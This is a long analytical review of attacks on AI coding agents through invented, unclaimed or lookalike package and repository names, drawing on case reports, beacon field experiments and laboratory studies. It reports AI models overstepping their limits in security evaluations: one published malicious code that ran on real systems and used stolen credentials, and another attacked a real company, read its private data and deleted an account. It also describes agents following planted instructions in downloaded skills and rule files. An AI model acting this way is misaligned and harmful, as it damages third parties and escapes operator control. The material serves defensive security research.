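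The malware supports this reading, since three of the nine internet addresses hidden in it belonged to the bank's group. In CloudSEK's tests, it looked up the bank's internal package repository before it contacted any of the attacker's servers. OpenSourceMalware had found the same three addresses but thought they might be connection tests or decoys. CloudSEK gives conflicting accounts of whether the malware stops when the bank's repository doesn't respond. The addresses and the package names still point to the same company, which would be an odd coincidence if a model had invented the names.

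This was very probably dependency confusion. The attacker may have used a model to write the packages, or even to extend the list of names, but that wouldn't make it slopsquatting, which relies on the victim's model inventing the name. Part of the list could also have come from the bank's public software. T-Bank publishes a design system called Taiga UI, and the attacker registered names for a supposed proprietary version of it.

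Each attack needs a different defence. Training a model to invent fewer names would not protect a coding agent inside the bank, because the private names it asked for would already be correct. The bank has to set up its package manager so that it never looks for private names on the public registry. Few agents outside the bank would have any reason to request these packages. CloudSEK found no evidence that the campaign had compromised anyone.

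OpenSourceMalware suspects that the August attack grew out of a similar campaign that published more than 250 npm packages in April and May. SafeDep documented packages from the earlier campaign whose README files posed as internal documentation from a company's platform team. Microsoft (2026) described packages that someone using a nearly identical alias published on 28 and 29 May under prefixes that copied real companies' internal ones, and called this dependency confusion too.

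The August campaign also shows how quickly the status of a name can change. According to CloudSEK, npm removed nine of the first ten packages on 1 August. The attacker resumed publishing about 25 hours later, and by 3 August three of the removed names carried malware again. An agent that looked up one of those names on three successive days could have got three different answers. Almost every publishing account held only one package, so closing an account did little to stop the attacker.

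### Plausible packages with persuasive documentation

In the cases so far, nobody has shown that an AI agent chose the malicious package. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) comes closer to showing this. Pezo, a researcher at the security company ReversingLabs, traced a campaign called PromptMink, in which attackers published more than 300 versions of 60 packages over seven months. ReversingLabs attributes the campaign to Famous Chollima, a group linked to North Korea.

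The campaign used two layers of packages. Those in the first layer, such as @solana-launchpad/sdk, were bait. They offered working functions for cryptocurrency projects, had confident documentation, and contained no malicious code themselves. Most of their dependencies were popular, genuine packages, but one or two were malicious packages from the second layer, so a developer who installed the bait also installed the malware.

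Because the malware was in a dependency of the bait package, the attackers could replace it without losing the bait's reputation. On 7 October 2025, npm removed the second-layer package @hash-validator/v2. The attackers republished its code that day under the name @validate-sdk/v2, then released a new version of the bait that depended on it. A reviewer who read only the code of the package the agent had selected would have found nothing wrong.

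A change in February 2026 added the bait package, @solana-launchpad/sdk, to an autonomous trading program called openpaw-graveyard. Pezo found that the change listed Claude Opus as a co-author. A month earlier, a bot on Moltbook, a site where AI agents post about their work, had written that the package contained a function it needed.

These names were plausible rather than invented by the victim's model. "Solana" is a real blockchain, and "launchpad" is a natural name for a service that launches new digital coins, so the bait name is closest to combosquatting. Some second-layer names imitated existing packages or functions. Pezo gives no evidence that a model had produced any of the names before the attackers registered them. The attackers did use language models to write the malware, and one README still contained a model's question about whether to obfuscate it too, but this doesn't show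 that a model produced the names.

Pezo argues that the campaign deceived coding agents more successfully than people. Two known users are weak evidence for that. Coding tools often add a co-author line to the changes they help write, which makes a model's involvement easy to find, whereas a person who copies a bad package from a website leaves no such label. The line also doesn't show whether Claude picked the package or the developer asked for it. Still, the case shows that a model can help add a malicious package that exists, works as documented, and doesn't rely on a misspelt name, so a check for invented or misspelt names would miss it.

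### Lookalikes that lead to genuine packages

The name plain-crypto-js, from the axios compromise of March 2026, is an example of combosquatting. A model could conceivably invent that name, but this was not slopsquatting, because axios itself brought the package in as a dependency and the attack didn't rely on anyone inventing the name. The name only had to look unremarkable to someone skimming the dependency list. A similarity check on the name the agent typed would have missed the attack, because that name, "axios", was correct.

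An attacker can also use a lookalike domain to take over a trusted package. In September 2025, Josh Junon, who maintained the popular JavaScript packages chalk and debug, received a fake npm email asking for an update to the account's two-factor authentication. The link led to npmjs.help instead of npm's real site, npmjs.com. Junon entered the login details there, and the attacker used them to publish malicious versions of 18 packages with more than two billion combined weekly downloads. The added code was designed to redirect cryptocurrency payments made through a victim's browser.

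That address differed from the real one only in its ending, so a filter that compared just the name "npmjs" would have found a perfect match. A browsing agent that manages a developer's accounts could receive the same email. If it logged in at the wrong address, any coding agent that later installed chalk could get malware under the package's real name.

### Two evaluations that reached real systems

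In 2026 Anthropic discovered that its models had attacked real organisations during security tests. Names were central to two of the incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gave the first account in July, and a later assessment by Anthropic (2026) corrected parts of it. In each test, a model had to break into a fictional company's computers to find a hidden piece of text. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models ran without the security safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products.

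In one test, Claude Mythos 5 found setup instructions that told a fictional company's employees to install a Python package that did not exist on PyPI. The model reasoned that whoever registered the name could run code on the employees' machines, and it set out to do so. Opening the PyPI account it needed was difficult, and the model spent most of its session trying email providers and looking for a phone number. After about 1,400 actions, it published a malicious package under that name.

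PyPI removed the package within about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. One leaked access credentials, which Claude Mythos 5 used to enter a security company's database. Anthropic at first identified only the system that leaked credentials as a security scanner. In the later assessment, Anthropic says it now believes all 15 belonged to security companies that automatically install new packages to check them.

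The incident shows that an unclaimed name in a document can lead to code running on other people's computers, even if no model invented the name and it doesn't resemble any other name. Early download counts are also a poor measure of the number of victims. Fifteen systems ran the package within an hour, and apparently none belonged to a developer who wanted it. The incident still caused harm, because one of the scanners exposed its owner's credentials.

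In the other test, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't find the hidden text on its assigned target and began looking for anything else that belonged to the fictional company. It found the website of a real company with a nearly identical name. In four runs, the model attacked that company. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, it downloaded users' email addresses, read private data and deleted an account.

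When the investigators paused the run and asked the model whether the company was real, it answered yes 89% of the time, so it had not mistaken the site for a simulation. When they asked whether it had permission to access the system, it answered yes 75% of the time, because the site was reachable from the exercise and had the right name. But when they asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model answered every time that it had none. Without such questions, its reasoning questioned ownership or authorisation in only 1.5% of repeated runs.

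Anthropic's investigators then replayed the attack with different information added:

| Information added | Runs in which the model went on accessing the site |
|---|---|
| None | about 69% |
| A domain registration record showing a business several years old | about 67% |
| A notice on the site that access was not permitted | about 23% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Most of the remaining activity after the notice was reading rather than attempts to change data or get past a login. The registration record made no clear difference because it only confirmed that the company was real, which the model had already established. The model had not checked whether this was the company it had been told to target. An agent that looks up a domain's age could make a similar mistake, since an old and legitimate site can still be the wrong one.

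These runs don't show how often an ordinary browsing agent would confuse two companies. The model had instructions to attack something, and it had failed for about 1,800 actions before it found the real site. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in normal use. But an agent that has to pay an invoice could just as easily assume that a matching name means a matching owner.

### Why these reports give no rate

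A case report can establish that something is possible and, if the evidence is good, how it happened. PromptMink shows that a malicious dependency can get into code that a model helped write, and the August campaign shows that attackers will register hundreds of names. We can't estimate from either case what share of an agent's installs will go wrong, because nobody has counted agents' installs or found all the bad ones.

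The number of malicious packages does not show how many people were affected. CloudSEK counted 993 in the August campaign and knew of no victims, while in the axios attack a single added package could reach everyone who installed the compromised release. Counts of the August campaign also differ by source. OpenSourceMalware tracked 788 packages, Socket's *Flooding Dropper* (2026) listed 789, and Sonatype reported 846 components. CloudSEK found more by searching its own collection of npm packages for the structure of the malware, and it considers 993 a minimum.

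Reports are also a skewed sample of attacks. Researchers can search public registries and code repositories, but a company whose agent installed malware on a private system may never notice or may not report it. Many of the published accounts come from companies that sell package scanners, which have a reason to favour new and alarming labels. That doesn't make their technical findings wrong, and CloudSEK's decoded addresses are strong evidence. But a tally based on headlines could count the August campaign as slopsquatting, typosquatting or dependency confusion.

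Churilov avoids much of this problem by starting from a fixed list of invented names and checking all of them. The resulting 1.1% is the share of the listed names that people have registered, and it doesn't measure how often agents install the packages. Comparing registries' logs of failed lookups with dated samples of model output could supply some of the missing information.

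## Field experiments with harmless packages

A researcher can test whether anyone would install a package under an unclaimed name by uploading a harmless one before an attacker takes the name. Anyone who installs the harmless package would probably have installed an attacker's package too.

Researchers can count the installs in two ways. Registries publish download figures, which show that some machine fetched the package but not whose machine it was. To learn more, a researcher can add a beacon, a few lines of code in the package that contact the researcher's server when they run. That contact means the machine ran the package's code, which is what an attacker needs.

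### An empty package called huggingface-cli

In March 2024, Lanyado reported the best-known early experiment in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*. Lanyado asked four models almost 48,000 "how to" questions about programming, and huggingface-cli was among the package names they invented. Lanyado then uploaded an empty package under that name and another under a nonsense name. Automated scanners and mirrors download new packages whatever they are called, so downloads of the nonsense package gave a rough measure of automatic traffic. Lanyado counted more than 30,000 "authentic" downloads of huggingface-cli in three months.

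*Hallucination Creates Security Holes*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives a lower figure of more than 15,000 downloads between December 2023 and March 2024, which is still a lot for an empty package. Lanyado also searched GitHub and found that several large companies used or recommended the package. Alibaba's installation instructions for a research project called GraphTranslator included the command `pip install huggingface-cli`.

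It's less clear why people were installing the package. In its report on the experiment, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, The Register blamed "the AI's bad advice" for thousands of installs. Some probably did start that way, but huggingface-cli is also a real command, and a person whose computer can't find it may well try to install a package of the same name without consulting a model. Once the mistake is in a project's instructions, everyone who follows them repeats it. An automated build server that follows them may download the package every time it runs, so one project could account for hundreds of downloads.

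The experiment showed that a package name that models invent can get thousands of installs. It provides little evidence about agents, because in early 2024 most people using these models still copied commands from a chat window by hand.

### How react-codeshift spread

Agents are a much more likely explanation for a smaller number of downloads in January 2026. Eriksen's *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* describes an npm package name, react-codeshift, that a model had apparently made by merging the names of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. The first is Facebook's general program for rewriting code automatically, and the second is a set of such rewrites for the JavaScript library React.

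Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido, traced the name to a single commit (a saved set of changes to a project) from 17 October 2025. It added 47 agent skills that a model had written and no human seems to have reviewed. At least two of them included an instruction to run `npx react-codeshift`. The npx tool, which comes with npm, runs a program by name. If the program isn't installed, npx offers to download a package of that name from the registry and run it immediately.

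By mid-January the command was in 237 code repositories. About 100 were direct copies of the original project that kept the file in the same place. One person had copied it into more than 30 repositories, and someone else had translated it into Japanese. None of the repositories was prominent.

All 237 go back to the same commit, so a model may have made this mistake only once. A sampling study could easily miss such a name, which became common only because people copied it.

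Eriksen registered react-codeshift as an empty package on 14 January 2026. npm recorded about 74 downloads on the first day, then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 on the next five. According to Eriksen, a new package normally gets 60 to 100 downloads on its first day from mirrors and security scanners, and then none if nobody uses it. The first-day count is therefore normal for a new package, and the evidence of real use is the 12 downloads over the next five days.

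Eriksen attributes those 12 downloads to agents following the skills. That is plausible, because skill files are written for agents and few people would read one and type out its commands. But Eriksen inferred this from the downloads and didn't observe any agents. Some of the downloads could have come from a slow scanner or another researcher who had noticed the name, and all 12 could have come from one machine. The count could also miss some runs, because npx caches packages and can run them again without a new download.

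### What a download count can show

Eriksen had been collecting unclaimed names since July 2025, when the documentation for MikroORM, a database library, recommended an npx command for a package that did not exist. *npx Confusion* describes how Eriksen searched the README files and scripts of every npm package for similar commands. Eriksen registered 14 of the missing names that July and 114 more in January 2026. By then the 128 packages had 121,539 downloads.

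These names are often the commands of real tools, so models didn't necessarily invent them. The tool's package has a different name, and its developers never registered the command's name. For instance, the command openapi-generator-cli belongs to a package called @openapitools/openapi-generator-cli. The table lists some of the names that Eriksen now holds.

| Name | Downloads | npm packages that mention it | GitHub search results |
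|---|---|---|---|
| openapi-generator-cli | 48,356 | 23 | 650 |
| cucumber-js | 32,110 | 28 | 856 |
| depcruise | 15,637 | 27 | 836 |
| styleguidist | 805 | 246 | 286 |
| mikro-orm-esm | 314 | 0 | 80 |
| git-scripts-pre-push | 93 | 126 | 133 |

The first three names account for 79% of all downloads. The number of times a name is mentioned in npm packages is a poor predictor of its downloads, since styleguidist has about ten times as many mentions as openapi-generator-cli but a sixtieth of the downloads.

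To estimate real use from a total, the first-day noise has to come off for every version released, because scanners fetch each new version again. If $D$ is the total number of downloads, $v$ the number of versions and $b$ the noise per version, then

$$\text{real downloads}\approx D - v\,b,\qquad 60\le b\le 100.$$

If mikro-orm-esm had a single version, subtracting the noise from its 314 downloads would leave between 214 and 254 real ones. With three versions, it would leave between 14 and 134. react-codeshift had about 86 downloads over six days, and the same subtraction leaves between −14 and 26, so the total alone can't separate real use from noise. The daily figures can separate them, provided that noise does stop after the first day.

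Eriksen's older packages suggest that 12 downloads in five days is unusual. Four of them, including git-scripts-pre-push, had between 83 and 99 total downloads each. They appear to be among the 14 registered in July. If so, their totals after six months were barely higher than what a package ordinarily gets on its first day.

The same arithmetic makes the headline figure less alarming. Eriksen's breakdown lists 14 packages with 108,161 downloads between them. That leaves 13,378 for the other 114, or about 117 each, little more than the automatic downloads one version gets. Most of those 114 look unused so far, though Eriksen had registered them only that month, so they'd had little time to attract real users. Publishing 114 packages would produce roughly 7,000 to 11,000 automatic downloads, which may explain part of the peak of 4,236 on 16 January. It can't explain all the downloads, because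 openapi-generator-cli alone had 3,994 in the latest week.

Eriksen warns that an attacker holding these names could have compromised about 4,000 machines a week. This estimate counts each download as a separate machine, but build servers often download the same package many times. Downloads fell over the Christmas holidays, so they evidently depend on people being at work. The drop doesn't show whether people or agents made the downloads, because people at work also start most agents.

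### Instructions written for agents

The strongest field evidence about agents comes from a study of llms.txt files, which are plain text pages that websites publish for language models. The press reported the study at the end of August 2026. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) explains that Jeremy Howard proposed the format in September 2024 to give a model a short guide to a site, with a summary and a list of links. On a software company's site, the file often also has installation commands.

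*AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a news report about researchers at Pandex, an Israeli startup, who looked for commands that pointed to unregistered packages or domains. They scanned 6,214 live domains belonging to defence contractors, big technology companies and members of the Fortune 500, and found 8,265 llms.txt files, including the longer llms-full.txt variant. Of these, 120 files, each on a different site (about 1.9% of the domains), named at least one unregistered package or domain.

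Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* gives different totals, with 8,565 files and 237 references to unclaimed names. The 237 is compatible with the 120 because one file can contain several bad references. However, one of the two file counts is probably a misprint.

The unclaimed packages were in six registries, including PyPI and npm. The unclaimed web addresses included lapsed domains and abandoned pages on hosting services such as Netlify. Some packages had moved or disappeared, and some names had been wrong from the start. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* also lists documentation invented by models as a possible cause. Models do write some of these files. Common Crawl found leftover chatbot text, such as an unfilled "[Insert company name]", in 1.43% of the 584,107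 files it analysed. Nobody has published how many of the 237 references were package hallucinations.

The researchers registered a handful of the names and put a beacon in each package. *AIエージェント向け「llms.txt」にサプライチェーンリスク* (三村, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. The first response arrived within four minutes, from systems the researchers identified as a Fortune 500 company's, and one from a second Fortune 500 company followed within the hour. A few dozen more came in over time, some from other large companies and some from startups.

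A response within four minutes is weak evidence that an agent was responsible. All 15 systems that ran Claude Mythos 5's malicious package within an hour were apparently security companies' scanners. A large company may run similar scanners on its own network, and their responses would look much the same from outside.

The researchers could check for this because their beacon also recorded its parent processes. The operating system tracks which program started which, so the beacon could trace an install back to whatever triggered it. For example, a coding agent might have started a command shell, which started npm, which started the beacon. The traces led to Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Hermes, an agent from Nous Research. None of the three companies had responded to requests for comment when the news report appeared.

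This is much better evidence than a download count, though the published accounts don't give the share of responses that had an agent in the chain. A chain also can't show whether the agent found the command in llms.txt or on an ordinary documentation page, or whether the user pasted it in.

The second possibility is plausible because hardly anyone seems to read llms.txt files. Common Crawl cites a study by the marketing software company Ahrefs in which 97% of the files were never requested. If that held for the 120 faulty files, only about four would have been requested. Coding agents probably read software companies' files more often than that. Still, correcting the llms.txt files would not remove the danger from any other page that contains the same command.

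In a separate test reported by 三村, the researchers ran five configurations of leading models with two agent programs on tasks that mentioned only the vendor's name. In some cases the agent looked up the official documentation by itself and installed the unregistered package it found there, which makes the documentation route more credible.

Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, told the press that "agents treat vendor docs as ground truth and don't question them". Hertz contrasts this problem with prompt injection, in which somebody plants text to make a model do what an attacker wants. The writer of vendor documentation means well, and the instruction becomes dangerous only when a stranger takes over the name. Common Crawl found four genuine prompt injections of the most blatant kind in its files, all apparently placed by technical people making a point. Neglected names look far more common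 in company files, although the samples differ and Common Crawl's search caught only familiar phrases.

### The Clerk command

In one case, somebody else had registered a name before the researchers did. Clerk sells login software for websites. Its @clerk/eslint-plugin package checks a customer's code for pages that lack a login check. Clerk says the package also includes a command that adds the missing checks.

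The command's safety depended on whether the developer had already installed the plugin. If they had, npx would run Clerk's code from their computer. Otherwise, it would request a package with the command's name from the registry, and that package belonged to a stranger. Clerk now tells developers to install the plugin first, but an agent that picks one command out of a page can easily skip the step before it. After the researchers contacted Clerk, it rewrote the command to name the plugin explicitly.

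A similarity filter might not have helped here, since the agent would have copied the name exactly as Clerk wrote it. Checking that the package existed would not have helped, because the package did exist.

The stranger's package, which OSV's *MAL-2026-11069* (July 2026) appears to describe, was not especially destructive. It had no working functions, but during installation it sent the user's name, the computer's name, the current folder and the time to an outside server. OSV classes it as malicious and describes it as a reconnaissance probe, and Tom's Hardware calls it real malware. However, someone running an experiment like Pandex's might collect much the same information, so the package's author could have been an attacker preparing for something worse or another researcher.

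### Why installs don't give a failure rate

All of these experiments count successes from the attacker's point of view. To say how often agents fail, one would also need to know how often they came across the name and left it alone:

$$\text{failure rate}=\frac{\text{encounters that end in an install}}{\text{all encounters with the name}}$$

The llms.txt study can't establish how often agents fail, because an agent that became suspicious and stopped would not have shown up in a download count or on the researchers' server. If 36 of the responses came from agents, for example, the data would fit a failure rate of 90% (if agents had encountered the study's names 40 times) as well as one of 0.09% (if they had encountered them 40,000 times).

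The number of installs is uncertain too. Some companies run agents in a sandbox, a closed environment that blocks outgoing connections, so a beacon inside it can't send a signal. Since July 2026, npm has also blocked dependencies' install scripts by default, which would stop any beacon that relied on one. If no signal arrives, the agent may have refused the package, or it may have installed it and something else stopped the beacon.

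The researchers also chose promising package names, as an attacker would, so their results describe attractive names. Lanyado picked one that looked like a real command, Eriksen noticed react-codeshift because it was in more than 200 repositories, and the Pandex team selected a handful from at least 237 references. Most of the names Eriksen registered in January drew hardly any traffic beyond scanners, and these may be more typical.

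The llms.txt study is the most convincing evidence of the three that agents install unclaimed packages outside the laboratory, because it identified the agents. Lanyado's experiment had by far the most downloads, but nothing connects them to an agent. The react-codeshift downloads are few, though the skill files seem the most likely source.

Registries could estimate how often agents refuse a package better than outside researchers can. An installer requests a package's information from the registry before downloading it, so a registry could count the requests that led to no download. Some of these would come from agents that refused the package, but others would come from security tools or people browsing. A laboratory experiment avoids this problem by giving an agent the package name and recording every run, including those in which the agent declines.

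### Running code on strangers' machines

The people who installed these packages had not agreed to take part in an experiment, but this matters little when the package is empty. Lanyado and Eriksen ran no code on anyone's computer and relied on figures that the registries already collect. They also kept the names away from attackers, which helped the people they were studying.

Even an empty package has side effects. While a name is unclaimed, the install command fails and somebody may notice the mistake. Once a researcher registers the name, the command succeeds, so the faulty instruction can go uncorrected for longer. The researcher then has to keep the name indefinitely, which may be difficult on PyPI because it removes empty placeholders. After a removal, the name is safe only if PyPI blocks it.

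A beacon is more serious because it runs a stranger's code inside a company without permission. 三村 reports that the Pandex researchers did not break into systems, install anything lasting or steal data, and that they withheld the companies' names while repairs were under way. The beacon recorded parent processes as well as the install, though 三村 describes it as reporting only that an install had happened. A list of running programs can reveal something about how a company works.

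A company that finds an unknown program contacting an outside server can't tell whether a researcher or a thief wrote it, and it may have to investigate either way. One could argue that the companies' own agents requested the code, but the owner of the Clerk lookalike could argue the same, and OSV still listed that package as malware.

The parent-process record makes the study more valuable, since without it nobody could have distinguished agents from scanners. The beacon could have collected less data, though, by checking the chain of parent processes on the machine itself and sending back only the name of any known agent it found and a random number to prevent double counting. The researchers could also have told the documentation's owners about each unclaimed name before testing it, but a quick correction would have ended the experiment.

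## Laboratory experiments with coding agents

Laboratory experiments record refusals as well as installs, and they test agents with tools, such as web search, that the models in the sampling studies lacked. The agent's model proposes a command, the program around it runs the command, and the model reads the output before choosing the next step. The agent can therefore check a package name before installing it, but it can also install the wrong package before anyone has looked at the name.

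### An early comparison with plain models

In 2025, TrendAI compared models with and without such tools. It instructed a model to write 100 programming tasks that required several Python libraries released within the past year. Eleven models attempted all 100 tasks without tools. TrendAI then took the ten tasks that had produced the most invented package names and ran them by hand through Cursor, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Cursor had three add-ons, which supplied current documentation, broke problems into steps and searched the web.

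The plain models invented no names on most tasks, but typically two to four on the worst ones. The agents invented roughly half as many, and Cursor with its add-ons invented the fewest. Choosing the models' ten worst tasks probably exaggerates the improvement, because some of those bad results were due to chance and the same models might have done better on a second try.

A bigger problem is that the tasks asked for made-up libraries. The five agent answers that TrendAI prints in full include 11 packages missing from PyPI, and eight of these match libraries that the task told the agent to use. In one answer, Codex listed four missing packages, all requested by name. In these cases, the agents went along with a false request rather than inventing names. A careful agent would have replied that it couldn't find the libraries.

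Two of the other three missing packages came from Cursor, which listed a JavaScript deployment tool and its plugin as Python packages. Cursor's web search could have confirmed that both exist without showing that they belong to a different registry. As TrendAI describes them, none of the three add-ons looked up names on PyPI.

### New projects are the hardest to name

*Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studied requests to download code projects and agent skills rather than packages. The attack, which the paper calls HalluSquatting, is slopsquatting with projects and skills that contain the attacker's harmful instructions. SecurityWeek's *‘HalluSquatting’ Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* describes the targets as repository or package names, but the paper's experiments didn't involve installs from PyPI or npm.

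The code projects were on GitHub, where a project's address consists of the owner's account name and the project name. People usually remember only the project name, so an agent asked to download the project has to supply the owner's name. Spira and colleagues first tested this on six models without tools. They asked each model 100 times for the command to download each of 15 projects, which gave 9,000 answers.

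The models gave the wrong address 0.9% of the time for five well-known projects created between 2013 and 2018, and 92.4% of the time for ten projects from 2025 that were trending on GitHub. In 53 of the 60 pairings of a model with a new project, the model never gave the right owner.

The likely reason is that the new projects appeared too late for the models' training data. Claude Opus 4.5 always identified the owners of two projects from January and February 2025, while Gemini 2.5, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The old projects were far more popular than the new ones, so popularity itself doesn't make a name hard. Popularity matters because many people ask for a trending project before models have learned its address. Later models may get the 2025 projects right and still fail in the same way on those from 2026.

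Most wrong addresses would be useless to an attacker. Some pointed to accounts that already belonged to someone else, and others contained a placeholder where the owner's name should be. Only 27% of the answers about new projects contained an address that an outsider could register.

The models made some of the same mistakes. Spira and colleagues collected 1,616 different addresses. Only 18 of these were both open to registration and given by more than one model, but models gave some of the 18 very often. For five of the ten new projects, the top-ranked answer across all six models was an address that anyone could register.

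### Searching before downloading

Spira and colleagues then gave the same new projects to two agents that can search the web, Gemini CLI and Cursor CLI. The error rates below exclude runs in which the agent gave no usable address.

| Agent and model | Runs with a web search | Wrong addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 15% | 82% |
| Cursor CLI with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31% | 71.5% |
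| Cursor CLI with four Gemini and GPT models | 59–99% | 1.5–8% |
| Cursor CLI with Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 0% |

Agents that searched more often made far fewer mistakes. In a further 1,500 runs with Cursor CLI, the address was right in 877 of the 939 cases where the agent searched (93.4%), and in only four of the 442 where it didn't.

The agents decided when to search, so runs with a search may have differed in other ways from runs without one. A comparison of two versions of Cursor CLI, with the same model and project, makes it more likely that searching itself helped. The January 2026 version searched in 5–15% of runs and gave a wrong address in 65–75%. The April version, when asked only to download the project, searched in 95% of runs and gave a wrong address in 5.6%.

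Small changes in wording affected whether an agent searched. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never searched and was always wrong when told to "clone" (download) one project, but it always searched and was always right when asked what the command was. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 nearly always searched when told to clone the project, but rarely or never did when told to print the command. Users can't be expected to know which phrasing suits which model, so the program would have to require the search.

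Searching doesn't always lead an agent to the right resource. One project shared its name with others, and agents got its address wrong about half the time even when they searched. An attacker can also get a fake resource into the search results.

### Skills with two names

One set of experiments used ClawHub, a marketplace with more than 56,000 skills for the personal assistant program OpenClaw and related programs. Each skill has a display name for people and a separate identifier for the installer. When a user asks for a skill by its display name, the agent has to work out the identifier.

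Spira and colleagues tested OpenClaw with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 14 skills, ten times each. In 127 of the 140 runs (91%), the agent chose an identifier that no genuine skill used. For one of the marketplace's most downloaded skills, four models chose the same wrong identifier in 38 of 40 runs. Two related assistants, ZeroClaw and NanoClaw, made the same kinds of mistake with Sonnet 4.6.

The researchers registered lookalikes on ClawHub for three skills with Chinese documentation, then searched for those skills in English. In each search, the lookalike ranked first and the genuine skill wasn't in the top ten. An agent that ran the same search and chose the top result would have installed the lookalike.

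The marketplace's installation guide, which OpenClaw gives to the model with every install request, seems to cause some of the errors. Six chat assistants that hadn't seen the guide made other mistakes, but none produced the wrong identifier that OpenClaw's models kept choosing for a popular skill.

According to the paper's abstract, agents used wrong names in up to 85% of project downloads and up to 100% of skill installations. Spira and colleagues picked trending projects and skills whose names were likely to confuse an agent, so these figures don't describe the average request. Some individual results for project downloads exceeded 85%. For example, the coding assistant Windsurf fetched the wrong project in all 20 attempts. Among the 14 chosen skills, the rate ranged from two wrong identifiers in ten runs to ten in ten.

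### After the wrong download

Spira and colleagues also tested whether agents would follow harmful instructions in what they downloaded. For one project, six coding assistants fetched the researchers' copy in 35–100% of attempts. They fetched it and then followed the planted instructions in 20–65% of attempts, depending on the assistant and the instructions. Some followed the instructions as soon as they downloaded the project, and others only after the user asked how to run it.

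For skills, the combined rate was 40–100%. The 40% came from OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 Codex, which ran the harmful code in four of ten runs and was the only model that fully inspected a skill's scripts before running them. The Claude models ran the harmful code every time once the skill was installed. Inspection can therefore stop an attack after the agent has got the name wrong, but most of these agents didn't fully inspect the scripts.

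The companies disagreed about who was responsible for the problem. GitHub replied that letting people register available names is expected behaviour and not a security risk. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI treated the issue as one of model behaviour, which their security reward programmes don't cover. ClawHub agreed that the wrong names were a risk and said it was considering reserving the most dangerous ones.

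An agent's standing instructions can also supply a bad name. In *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) altered the rule files that programmers share to guide their agents. In the main experiment, the altered files made agents import a chosen lookalike package in an average of 79% of tasks.

### Misspelt packages in setup instructions

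*Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) describes the experiment closest to an ordinary typosquatting attack. Bagmar and Saraf put misspelt package names, with no hidden commands, into the setup files of small Python projects. They then asked agents, without mentioning security, to read the files, install everything the project needed and check that it worked.

The experiment tested 40 misspelt package names three times each with nine combinations of an agent program and a model, for a total of 1,080 runs. A run counted as a failure if the agent ran an install command with the wrong name, even if it corrected the mistake afterwards. It counted as a success if the agent used the right name from the start or gave a warning before installing anything.

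Agents failed in 91 runs (8.4%). They missed obvious misspellings in a README file in only two of 270 runs, and they corrected every misspelling in the file that formally lists a project's dependencies. The other 89 failures came from two groups of names. In the first, most names differed from the real ones only by a hyphen or dot. In the second, the README gave an innocent-sounding explanation along with the misspelt name.

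| Agent program and model | Changed hyphen or dot (30 runs) | Misspelling with an explanation (30 runs) | All names (120 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, automatic choice of model | 28 | 17 | 46 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 12 | 24 |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| Copilot CLI, Sonnet 4.6 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Codex, GPT-5.3-codex | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 |
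| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copilot CLI, Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Cursor accounts for half of the failures. Claude Haiku 4.5 did better than the more expensive Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the same program. Opus 4.8 had no failures in 120 runs, but the 95% interval for its true failure rate reaches about 3%, and it would be wider if it accounted for the repeated use of each name.

An important limitation of the experiment is that nobody had registered the misspelt names, so the install commands couldn't fetch anything. In 68 of the 91 failures, the agent went on to flag the problem. Bagmar and Saraf rightly count these as failures, because a registered package could already have run its code. But the error from the failed install may have prompted some of the warnings, so the agent might have noticed nothing if an attacker had registered the name.

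The same problem could make the success rate too high. An agent that looks up an unregistered name before installing finds that it doesn't exist, which is a much clearer warning than an unfamiliar package. Bagmar and Saraf saw a similar effect in a smaller Rust test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 corrected a misspelt name only because the build failed, while Opus 4.8 recognised it as a likely typosquat. In their npm test, Opus 4.8 caught the misspelt name in every run, but Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 installed the package without comment.

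The hyphen results may also overstate the danger on PyPI. PyPI rejects names that are too similar to existing ones and ignores hyphens and dots when comparing names, so an attacker might be unable to register many of these names there.

Bagmar and Saraf report one case with a registered lookalike on PyPI. A user asked Claude Opus 4.8 to install tdqm, which swaps two letters of tqdm, a popular tool for showing progress bars. The model installed it. When the user pointed out that it hadn't checked the package, it listed the checks it should have made. The package was harmless and only redirected users to the real one. The same model caught all 120 misspelt names in project files but accepted this one from its user, though a single conversation can't establish a failure rate.

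### Correct names from the wrong place

Agents did much worse when the name was plausible but the project's instructions pointed to an untrusted registry. Bagmar and Saraf set up a registry on the same computer and offered a package that would collect the names of the user's stored settings. In Claude Code, Opus 4.8 refused to install it in all ten runs, and instead downloaded the package, unpacked it and read the code. Most other combinations of model and coding tool installed it every time.

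The program running the model made a large difference. On an identical project, Opus 4.8 caught the attack in only nine of 30 runs in GitHub's Copilot CLI. But when the registry was on an outside website, Sonnet 4.6 caught the attack in all ten Copilot CLI runs and in none of the Claude Code runs.

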